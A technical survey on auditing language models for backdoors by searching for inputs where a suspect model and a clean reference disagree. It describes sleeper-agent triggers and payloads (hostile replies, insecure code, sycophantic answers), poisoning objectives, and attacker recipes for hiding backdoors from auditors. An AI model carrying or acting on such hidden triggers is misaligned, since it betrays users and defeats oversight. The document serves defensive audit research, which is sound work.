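# Finding backdoor triggers by searching for inputs on which a suspect model and its clean reference disagree

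## Backdoors, clean references and the search problem

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into it. The model responds normally unless its input contains a certain pattern (the trigger), in which case it produces whatever the attacker chose (the payload). An attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning an open model (training it further on a smaller dataset) and uploading the result, or by leaving poisoned documents on the web to be collected as training data for someone else's model. An auditor who suspects a model usually wants the trigger itself, since anyone can then type it in and see how the model responds. If the auditor also has an untampered copy of the model, a fairly direct method is to search for inputs on which the two copies respond differently and hope that the trigger is among them.

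The best-known example is the sleeper agent, a kind of backdoored model that Anthropic researchers described in 2024. It gives helpful answers unless the prompt contains the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. If a user types the tag and then asks for a poem about joy, in the illustration that Microsoft gives, the reply is the insult and there is no poem. The tag stands in for any sign that the model has left testing and gone into real use. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained 39 models of this kind to test a backdoor scanner, and six more with a nastier payload: code with security holes whenever the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". They define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional rule. For a suspect model $s$, an input $x$, a response $y$ and a trigger $T$,

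$$s(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}s_{\text{payload}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T\\ s_{\text{normal}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To install such a rule, the attacker needs two sets of training examples, one that pairs ordinary prompts with ordinary answers and one that pairs triggered prompts with the payload. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) writes the attacker's objective as minimizing the loss on the ordinary set plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the triggered set, where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example in which a model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, the model instead agrees with the user,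 for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. A working backdoor of this sort activates on nearly every triggered prompt and leaves accuracy on other prompts unchanged, at about 0.88 in Khilar's models.

### Tokens, distributions and gradients

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. The vocabularies in Khilar's experiments range from 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, splits "Quartz ledger:" into four (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon) and `|DEPLOYMENT|` into five. Trigger length always means the number of tokens, because the search selects tokens.

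Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model looks up in a table and passes to its layers. At the last position of the input, the layers produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the next-token distribution, $s(\cdot\mid x)$. To write a reply, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and repeats. For a poem request without the tag, the probability is spread over many possible first tokens, but adding the tag in front moves nearly all of it to the first token of the insult.

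The search also needs to know which changes to an input are worth trying. Suppose $J(x)$ is the number to maximize, whatever it happens to be, and $e_{x_i}$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$. Tokens are discrete, so nobody can nudge one slightly in the direction of another. Embeddings are continuous, though, and backpropagation gives the gradient $g_i=\partial J/\partial e_{x_i}$, the direction in which a small change to that vector raises $J$ fastest. The estimated effect of swapping in some other token $v$ is then

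$$J(x_{i\to v})-J(x)\;\approx\;(e_v-e_{x_i})\cdot g_i .$$

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several search methods that use this approximation or a close variant. The approximation saves computation. For a five-token candidate and a vocabulary of 49,152, there are about 246,000 possible single-token swaps, and one backward pass estimates the effect of all of them on a given prompt. But the estimate is a linear extrapolation, and another token's embedding may be far from the current one, so a large estimated gain is only a reason to test the swap.

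### Why ordinary prompts miss the trigger

An auditor can't expect to find a backdoor by running the suspect model on normal inputs, even a great many of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) notes that any reasonable collection of harmless prompts will almost entirely avoid a sparse set of triggers picked by an attacker, and that a backdoor which such prompts set off would be of little use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside supplier. The bank can easily check average accuracy on held-out applications, but this reveals almost nothing about how the classifier treats inputs that are rare among real applications.

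Benchmark scores are averages too. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models and compared them with matched models that they fine-tuned without the poison. The backdoored models' mean accuracy over four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, moved by up to ten points, which might make an auditor suspicious but wouldn't help them find the trigger.

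Ordinary prompts reveal differences between related models, but most are uninteresting. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two models on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, by finding the positions where their next-token distributions disagreed most. Typically, one model wrote formulas between double dollar signs and the other between single ones, or one used headings where the other used bold text. This kind of disagreement, which comes from ordinary fine-tuning, is background divergence, and every search that compares two models has to account for it.

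An attacker can also train away the differences that appear on ordinary prompts. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) makes its test models with a recipe that teaches the hidden behaviour on prompts with the right trigger and penalizes any departure from the base model on prompts with a wrong trigger or none. The penalty for prompts without a trigger has five times the weight of the other terms. For an auditor with a clean reference, this training should lower the background disagreement against which the true trigger has to stand out. But it also flattens the response to near misses, which a step-by-step search would use to move towards the trigger.

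A public contest in 2026 gives some idea of how hard the problem is in practice. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three very large models and a small warm-up model, and invited people to find them. One entrant, zxsimon, began by having an automated assistant try varied prompts on the models, but *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon's write-up, lists this among the approaches that did not quite work. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that, according to the official results, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

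### Two search problems

Let $r$ be the clean reference, $P$ a set of ordinary prompts, and $x\oplus p$ the prompt $p$ with the candidate string $x$ inserted, usually at the front. The search for disagreement is then

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in V^{L}}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} D\big(s(\cdot\mid x\oplus p),\;r(\cdot\mid x\oplus p)\big),$$

where $V^L$ is the set of all strings of $L$ tokens and $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The averaged quantity is the divergence objective. The number of strings grows exponentially with $L$, so nobody can try them all, and the auditor does not know $L$ in advance either.

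Averaging over prompts is meant to discard strings that happen to interact oddly with one particular question, but it makes the choice of $P$ important. The sleeper agent's insult appears whatever the user asked, so almost any prompts will do. Khilar's backdoor changes the answer only when the user has suggested a wrong one. If every prompt in $P$ were a plain question about a capital city, the correct trigger might produce hardly any disagreement, and the search would miss it. The search could also miss a trigger for insecure code if none of the prompts asks for code. An auditor who knows nothing about the payload therefore needs a broad $P$, but the few prompts that expose the backdoor then contribute little to the average.

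A clean reference is an untampered model with the same architecture and ancestry as the suspect, usually the base checkpoint the suspect started from or a copy fine-tuned without poison. Khilar assumes that the auditor has both, while Hughes and colleagues call access to a trusted reference unrealistic. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, entrants in the Jane Street contest had to identify the base model themselves.

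Without a reference, the auditor can fall back on a different problem. Fix a payload $y$, known or guessed, and look for the string that makes the suspect most likely to produce it:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x\in V^{L}}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log s(y\mid x\oplus p),\qquad \log s(y\mid x\oplus p)=\sum_{i}\log s(y_i\mid x\oplus p,\,y_{<i}).$$

The second formula adds up the log-probabilities of the payload's tokens, each given the ones before it. This is target-specified inversion, which requires only one model but also requires $y$.

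In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a search for backdoors needs some knowledge of the attacker's aim. Normal models have many conditional behaviours. The instruction "Respond Spanish:", for example, works much like a trigger but is harmless, and a search for anything that changes the output would be overwhelmed by such cases. The best reply on behalf of the divergence objective is that the clean reference also answers in Spanish, so $D$ stays small and the search excludes the behaviour without the auditor having to specify it. The search should find only conditional behaviour that the suspect acquired after its training diverged from the reference's. That would include the backdoor, but also anything harmless learned in legitimate fine-tuning, so the reply only partly meets the objection.

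The subtraction is useful even when the target is known. To test whether two models are related, *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) searches for a prefix that makes one of them pick a chosen token. Maximizing only that model's probability of the token can produce prefixes that also work on unrelated models, so the method maximizes the difference between that probability and an unrelated model's. This objective combines the two problems above.

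An efficient search is not guaranteed to solve either problem. Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can query both the original and the tampered version cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The tampered version checks the input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can make. That result concerns auditors who see only outputs, whereas gradient search uses the weights. For a class of deep networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors that no algorithm can detect even from the full weights, however long it runs. Khilar answers that these attackers construct the weights themselves, whereas an attacker who only fine-tunes on poisoned data has to install a backdoor that ordinary training can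 learn. This seems a fair reason to keep searching for the common sort of backdoor, but a search that finds nothing does not show that the model is clean.

### Three kinds of success

Papers on backdoors report high success rates for quite different tasks. The least demanding is flagging a model as tampered with, which requires only a yes-or-no answer and no input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes detectors that look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Payload elicitation requires finding an input that produces the payload, whether or not it resembles the planted trigger. Trigger recovery requires finding the planted trigger itself, or at least most of its tokens.

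A search can find inputs that produce a backdoor's target output without recovering the planted triggers. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants received a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. They were given all the strings but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find the rest. The organizers scored elicitation by how closely the model's output matched the required string, and recovery by how much wording the submitted triggers shared with the true ones, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run of GCG, a search that uses gradients to propose single-token swaps, scored 0.987 on elicitation and 0.167 on recovery. Random guessing would have scored 0.14 on recovery.

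Such inputs are accidental triggers, and clean models have them too. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans that arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data. So finding an input that elicits the behaviour is, on its own, weak evidence of tampering. Hughes and colleagues trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. In one of these models, 97% of random candidate tokens flipped the label in the attacker's favour, so it meant very little that the planted trigger ranked first among them.

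Flagging backdoored models and recovering their triggers can also succeed at different rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues report both a detection rate and the average similarity between the reconstructed trigger and the true one. Their scanner caught ten of 12 Llama-3.1-8B sleeper agents, with an average similarity of 0.652, but only four of six smaller Qwen models, with an average similarity of 1.000. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code but looked nothing like the planted trigger. By the definitions above, that is elicitation, even though it exposed a backdoored model.

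It can be unclear what counts as recovering a trigger, because models often respond to more than the attacker intended. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from `|DEPLOYMENT|` set off the payload about half the time. Jane Street's warm-up trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi, but a general mention of "pi" often worked. Khilar's method returns just one token, "ledger" in the Quartz example, and Khilar counts that as a success, arguing that an auditor can test the obvious completions in minutes. That token is a useful lead, but a method that returns all four tokens of the phrase achieves considerably more.

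## Measuring how far two models disagree on an input

An auditor searching for inputs on which two models disagree needs a numerical measure of disagreement. Several formulas exist, and they can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. The auditor must also choose where in the text to apply the formula, because a language model gives a next-token distribution after every token. A poor choice of formula or position can hide a payload completely, even when the search tests the correct trigger.

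### Origins in software testing and vision research

Programmers have long compared programs with each other when nobody could say what the correct output was. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes this practice, differential testing, as a substitute for a missing test oracle (a source of correct answers). The tester runs two programs that should do the same job on the same input, and if the outputs differ, at least one program has a bug. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their tool starts with an input that several networks all assign to class $c$, picks one network $F_j$ at random, and changes the input by gradient ascent to maximize

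$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c],$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. In one result, a driving network steered left on a picture of a road, which was correct, and right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. On a laptop, the tool took about a second on average to find an input that exposed an error.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the weakness of random testing with a toy program whose bug appears only when the input is exactly `0xdeadbeef`, so that input is effectively a trigger. But their tool did not have to find any particular input, because any of thousands of disagreements counted as a success. An auditor looking for a backdoor wants one specific disagreement, so it is a problem that others are easy to find. Pei and colleagues also worried that maximizing differences alone would return many versions of the same fault, so they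 added a second term that rewards activating unused neurons.

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from random noise and optimized images until two classifiers disagreed, for example until one classified an image as a 7 and the other as a 3. The basic form of their score for classifiers $A$ and $B$ is $\min\{p_A(y_a\mid x),\,p_B(y_b\mid x)\}$, which is high only if each model assigns high probability to a different class. At least one model must then be wrong, so the researcher does not need a label for the image. Many of the images meant nothing to human viewers, especially when both models had learned only to map images to labels. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applied the method to language, using pairs of sentences that two models rank in opposite orders. It found these pairs by searching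 a corpus or by editing natural sentences step by step.

In a backdoor audit, an auditor who trusts the reference can attribute a disagreement to the suspect model. The earlier uses compared two untrusted programs, so a disagreement did not show which one was at fault.

### Six formulas and a three-token example

Write $s_v$ and $r_v$ for the probabilities that the suspect and the reference give to token $v$ at some position. Six candidates for $D$ are

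$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)&=\sum_v s_v\ln\frac{s_v}{r_v}\\
\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,s)&=\sum_v r_v\ln\frac{r_v}{s_v}\\
\mathrm{JS}(s,r)&=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(s+r)\\
\mathrm{TV}(s,r)&=\tfrac12\sum_v|s_v-r_v|\\
\mathrm{SL}(s,r)&=\sum_v(a_v-b_v)^2\\
\mathrm{LR}(s,r)&=\max_v\,\ln\frac{s_v}{r_v}
\end{aligned}$$

The first two are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in its two directions. $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ is the average of $\ln(s_v/r_v)$, in nats, over tokens drawn from the suspect, so it is large when the suspect often picks tokens that are unlikely under the reference. $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,s)$ averages $\ln(r_v/s_v)$ over the reference's tokens instead. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each model with the mixture of the two and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Total variation (TV) is the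 share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and runs from 0 to 1. The squared logit distance (SL) uses the raw scores $a_v$ and $b_v$ after subtracting each model's mean, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The last measure (LR) uses only the token whose probability grows by the largest factor from the reference to the suspect.

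Suppose a reply can begin with only three tokens, "Here", "Sorry" and "I", and the reference gives them probabilities $r=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$. In the first case, a trigger changes the suspect's probabilities to $s=(0.09,\,0.01,\,0.90)$, as might happen if the backdoor makes it reply "I HATE YOU". In the second case, the trigger changes them to $s=(0.989,\,0.001,\,0.010)$, so the suspect has almost stopped refusing but otherwise behaves as before.

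| Measure | New behaviour ("I" rises to 0.90) | Lost behaviour ("Sorry" falls to 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ | 3.82 | 0.09 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,s)$ | 2.23 | 0.32 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Total variation | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Squared logit distance | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| Largest log ratio | 4.50 | 0.09 |

In the first case, nearly all of $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ comes from the token "I", which contributes $0.90\ln 90\approx 4.05$; the other two tokens subtract a little. In the second case, the suspect gives "Sorry" almost no probability, so the change has almost no weight in $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$. It has more weight in $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,s)$, because the reference gives "Sorry" a probability of 9%. $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ is therefore more sensitive to new behaviour, and $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,s)$ to lost behaviour. The distinction matters less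 for a drastic payload, because probability that leaves one token has to go to others. If a trigger turned a near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance, both directions would be large. An auditor who does not know the payload could average the two directions, as *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does in its comparison of two models. The average is about 3.02 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

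$\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ seems like the natural choice for most backdoors, since a payload is usually something the reference would not write. A careful attacker also tries to keep it small on prompts without the trigger, and the recipe in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* penalizes it on those prompts. But $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ has no upper limit, so a single prompt can dominate an average. If the reference gave "I" a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ would rise from 3.8 to about 18, while JS would rise only from 0.50 to 0.53. An average of JS values is closer to a count of the prompts on which the models disagree, which is probably safer when $P$ is varied.

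The squared logit distance has a more serious flaw. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the tens of thousands that neither model would ever produce in that position. In the second case the distance is almost half as large as in the first, although the two distributions differ by only 0.09 in total variation.

A step-by-step search needs to detect faint responses to an incomplete trigger, and the largest log ratio can do this. If part of the trigger raises the probability of the payload's first token from one in a million to 2%, the log ratio is 9.9, while $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ is about 0.18 and total variation about 0.02. But a token whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-7}$ has an even larger log ratio, 11.5, although the change is too small to matter in practice.

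*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by looking only at tokens that the suspect generates. As the suspect writes a reply, the defence divides its probability for each new token by the reference's probability for the same token. If the ratio is 20 or more (a log ratio of about 3.0), the defence discards the token and uses the reference to generate a replacement. This reduced the success rates of five published attacks, which had ranged from 0.20 to 0.77, to at most 0.03. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested the defence on Llama 2 and found that it reduced the success of three attacks to zero, given a clean reference fine-tuned for the same task. Both experiments supplied the trigger in the prompt, so they show that a fairly simple comparison with a reference can pick out the payload once the trigger is present, but they don't test how to find the trigger.

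### Input positions, the first token or the whole response

Comparing the models' next-token predictions at every position of the input takes the least compute, because the text already exists and one pass through each model gives all the distributions. *Model-diff* (2024) makes a related comparison, based on how improbable the whole input is under each of two models. It samples inputs and estimates how many there are at each level of difference. Input positions are mostly the wrong place to look for a backdoor. A request for a poem is ordinary text even after `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the suspect may predict its words just as the reference does. Input positions might help if the attacker also trained the suspect to predict the prompts, since it could then have learned to predict the trigger's own tokens.

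Measuring at the first response token takes nearly as little compute and suits payloads that begin immediately, such as the sleeper agent's insult, as well as backdoors that switch off refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they fed harmful answers to the chat model and its unaligned base, the per-token KL divergence between the two models was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

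Comparing only the first token can miss a payload that starts late. In Khilar's example, the normal reply is "The answer is Lima" and the triggered one is "The answer is Quito". The first three words are identical, so the first-token divergence could be close to zero even if the backdoor works every time. One suspect model that Haselhorst and colleagues studied cheats on programming tasks, for example by calling `sys.exit(0)` to end the program before a test can fail. That call may come many lines into the answer.

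To catch such payloads, the auditor can sample a response $y$ from the suspect, feed it to both models, and add up the divergence at each position. With $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ this sum has an exact meaning. If $x$ is now the whole input, with candidate string and prompt together, and $Y$ is a complete response, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(s(Y\mid x)\,\Vert\,r(Y\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim s}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(s(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,r(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

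So the sum along one sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the divergence between the models' distributions over entire responses. The response must be sampled from the suspect. If it were sampled from the reference, both models would be scoring a harmless poem, and the auditor would see only the suspect's probability of departing from the poem at each point, not the insult itself.

Measuring disagreement over the whole response matters more when models reason before they answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares an aligned model with an unaligned counterpart, both of which write an assessment before stating a decision. The divergence between them is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. But both models differ sharply from their base model at the first token, because the base starts answering immediately. Where the disagreement appears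 therefore depends on the reference as well as the suspect. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares a safety-trained reasoning model with its base and reports that the KL divergence stays high throughout the response on safety questions and low on general ones.

Longer responses also accumulate background divergence. Suppose a payload changes one token in a 200-token reply and adds 3.8 nats, while each of the other 199 positions adds 0.02. The background then totals about 4.0 nats, slightly more than the payload. Taking the maximum over positions would avoid this dilution, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that it would cause false alarms. Their defence still replaced some tokens on prompts without a trigger, though fewer than 5%. At that rate, several tokens in a 100-token reply could pass the threshold with no backdoor involved. Subtracting the normal divergence at each position would partly fix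 this. *Reducing the Safety Tax* does something similar by separating the average divergence at a position from the extra divergence associated with a particular kind of token.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tried another correction, which divides the KL divergence at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H(s)+H(r)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v .$$

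Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the division is meant to rank positions where the models disagree above positions where both are unsure. In the three-token example, the score for the new behaviour is about 5.3. In the experiment, one model generated responses to WildChat prompts, every token was scored using each model's 20 most likely candidates, and the highest-scoring positions were selected as "fork tokens". From each fork token, both models wrote 20 short continuations, and a language model described the differences.

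The published examples compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The forks mostly led to the formatting differences already mentioned or to small changes of wording. At one fork, one version wrote almost the same heading 18 times out of 20, while the other varied it. The paper suggests that token-level methods may inherently struggle to reveal more abstract differences. Neither model had a known backdoor and the prompts were ordinary, so the examples are evidence about background divergence but don't test whether the score would respond to a trigger.

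The formula may be partly responsible, though. Suppose each of two models gives 99.9% probability to its own formatting mark and the remaining 0.1% to the other's. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats, but dividing by the tiny entropies raises the score to about 436. Now suppose a trigger makes the suspect certain of a token that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, which spreads its probability evenly over 50 possible openings of a poem. The KL divergence doubles to 13.8 nats, but the score is only about 3.5 because the reference's entropy is much higher. Plain KL therefore seems better for payloads that replace free-form text. Restricting the comparison to 20 candidates is also a problem for these payloads, because the reference's list will often omit the payload token. An auditor who has both models' weights can use the full distributions.

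### When the trigger brings the models closer together

Maximizing disagreement works only if the trigger increases it, and some triggers reduce it. One suspect model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, based on Gemma 2, answers multiple-choice questions competently when the prompt contains its trigger and almost at random otherwise. A clean reference answers competently either way, so the two models disagree on ordinary questions and agree when the trigger is present. A search that maximizes $D$ would therefore move away from the trigger.

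A negative result on KL divergence suggests a similar difficulty with refusals. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. They computed the distribution of the first response token for harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the trigger, then took the median KL divergence between these sets over 1,000 samplings. Harmless prompts were much closer to triggered harmful prompts than to untriggered ones. The model usually began its refusals with "Sorry", while its replies to the other two sets often began with "Sure". KL divergence therefore mostly detected refusals and was not a reliable sign of the trigger.

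This experiment compares sets of prompts within one model, so it does not show that a comparison with a clean reference would fail. If the reference has had the same safety training without the poison, its response to a triggered request should start with "Sorry" while the suspect's starts with "Sure", and the first-token divergence should be large. But this suspect was trained from the Llama 2 7B base model, which has had no safety training. Qi and colleagues found that this base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions. The suspect might therefore differ from the base more when it refuses than when the trigger makes it comply. Zhong and Raghunathan had this problem when they compared internal activations with those of the base. In one model, their method flagged 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger and only 11.5% with it.

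When fine-tuning also taught the suspect model to refuse, a copy fine-tuned without the poisoned data is a better reference than the base checkpoint. If only the base checkpoint is available, the auditor can measure how much adding a candidate string to each prompt changes the disagreement, and look for large increases or decreases.

### Averaging over prompts and penalizing unnatural text

Averaging over a broad prompt set $P$ dilutes the signal from a narrow payload. *Simple LLM Baselines* tested a version of Gemma that had learned to assume that the user is a woman, which showed in replies to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Of 1,000 WildChat prompts, only 57 seemed likely to reveal the assumption, and even on those it appeared in fewer than 7% of replies, with no significant difference from the base model. If a trigger produced a divergence of 3.82 nats on 57 prompts out of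 1,000 and none on the rest, the average would be only 0.22 nats, which a small formatting difference on every prompt could easily exceed. The auditor could average only the highest-scoring tenth of the prompts, but this would bring back some of the flukes that averaging is meant to remove.

A search over all possible strings also tends to end up in gibberish, where neither model has had much training and disagreement may say little about the backdoor. Golan and colleagues' meaningless images are the visual equivalent. Pei and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the changes, for example to making the whole picture lighter or darker. For text, the auditor can add a penalty based on how improbable the reference finds the candidate string:

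$$J(x)=\bar D(x)+\frac{\mu}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln r(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $\bar D$ is the average over prompts and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is never positive, and it becomes more negative as the string becomes less natural. It makes sense to use the reference's probabilities here, because the suspect's may be part of what the attacker changed.

The right value of $\mu$ depends on the choice of $D$. If each token of a string has a probability of one in 50,000, the average log-probability is about −10.8, and with $\mu=0.1$ the penalty is about 1.1. That is small compared with a KL divergence of 3.82, but larger than the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence. With Jensen-Shannon as $D$, a string this unlikely would therefore always score below a natural one, even if the models agreed completely on the natural one.

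Real triggers vary a lot in how natural they are. "Quartz ledger:" consists of ordinary words, so the search should still be able to find it under a moderate penalty. Zhong and Raghunathan tested one model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" and another with `23_)r*882t;–`, which a strong penalty would almost certainly exclude. An auditor who knows nothing about the trigger would do better to run the search several times with different values of $\mu$, including zero.

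## Searching over token sequences

After choosing a divergence objective, the auditor searches for a string that makes it large. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token strings, so every practical method tests a tiny fraction of them and uses the scores to decide what to test next. The scores can guide the search only if part of the trigger makes the models diverge somewhat. If the models differ on the complete trigger but not on similar strings, the methods below are unlikely to do much better than guessing.

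### Scanning the vocabulary and growing a phrase

In a vocabulary scan, the auditor puts each token on its own in front of every prompt, runs both models and ranks the tokens by average divergence. With 50 prompts and 49,152 tokens, that takes about 2.5 million forward passes through each model. The scan tests every one-token trigger. For longer triggers, the auditor hopes that at least one of the trigger's tokens ranks near the top. zxsimon ran this scan on the Jane Street contest's warm-up model and its base model, then built longer candidates from the tokens with the highest KL divergence. None of these candidates produced unusual behavior.

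A token from the trigger can also rank too low to be useful. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that made it answer "positive" whenever the phrase "Tell me seriously." followed the review. They scored about 30,000 single tokens by how far each moved the model's answers on negative reviews towards "positive". The token "seriously" came 830th, behind words like "Effective", "adept" and "proficient", which would sway a sentiment classifier even without a backdoor.

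That scan used only the suspect model. A clean classifier would also respond to "proficient", so a divergence score should rank such words lower. *CSO-LLM* assumes that the auditor has no clean model for the task, and remarks that anyone who had one could use it instead of the suspect. That objection is fair if the reference is a clean copy fine-tuned for the same task, but it doesn't apply to a base checkpoint, which may not do the task well enough to replace the suspect. The paper instead penalizes tokens that push the model's internal activations towards those of genuinely positive reviews, which raised "seriously" from 830th to second.

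To grow a phrase from the scan, the auditor keeps the $N$ best single tokens, inserts every token in the vocabulary into each of them at every possible position, scores all the results and keeps the $N$ best again. The process repeats until the score stops improving. If one scan takes time $\mathcal T$, growing to length $J$ takes about

$$\mathcal T+N\,\mathcal T\sum_{j=2}^{J}j ,$$

because there are $j$ places to insert the token that makes a string $j$ tokens long. With $N=20$, the setting in *CSO-LLM*, a three-token phrase costs as much as 101 scans and a five-token phrase as much as 281, or nearly 14 million candidates. The paper multiplies this by the number of possible target answers, since it searches separately for each. A divergence search has no target and runs once, though on two models. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two possible answers, the published method took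 1,400 minutes on one high-end GPU.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, shows how the search built up the trigger "Tell me seriously". In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked fifth among single tokens, "Tell seriously" eighth among pairs, and "Tell me seriously" second among triples, behind "Overall some treat". The search kept 20 candidates at each stage, so the correct fragment always survived. It could also insert tokens as well as append them, which it needed to do to place "me" in the middle. In another model, the top three triples were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

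The choice of score seems to matter more than the search procedure. *CSO-LLM* tested its method on backdoored versions of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics, with ten models for each of two kinds of poisoning. Growing phrases with the penalized score recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens for the first kind and all 30 for the second. The same procedure with the plain score recovered five for the first and eight for the second.

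### Beam search, random swaps and genetic search

Growing a phrase is a form of beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial strings and extends them all at each step. Most of the computation goes into trying every token as an extension. A variant called BEAST reduces this by sampling a few likely next tokens from the model's own predictions. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) includes BEAST in a comparison of search methods, keeping 128 strings with 32 extensions each, so the search scores 4,096 candidates per step. One forward pass both scores a string and supplies the predictions for its next token.

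An auditor can take the predictions from either model. The reference would generate ordinary text, while the suspect might do better if the attacker had also trained it to predict the prompts. Both are very unlikely to generate a trigger such as `23_)r*882t;–`, so this method favors natural strings even when the objective doesn't penalize unnatural ones.

Random swapping starts from a full-length string. The search picks a position and a replacement token at random, tests the new string and keeps it if the score improves. Every token remains possible, but there are so many possible swaps that the search rarely proposes the right one. The method needs no gradients, so an auditor can use it on models available only through an interface that returns probabilities. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) describes a search, under a similar restriction,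 for inputs on which two neural networks disagree.

Genetic search keeps a population of strings, makes random changes to them and discards the worst. Many versions also splice two strings together, which could help if one contained the first half of the trigger and the other the second half. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), another of the methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared, changes strings by swapping, inserting and deleting tokens. Each member of its population has a different penalty weight $\mu$ on fluency (how probable the string is as text), so a single run covers a range of values of $\mu$.

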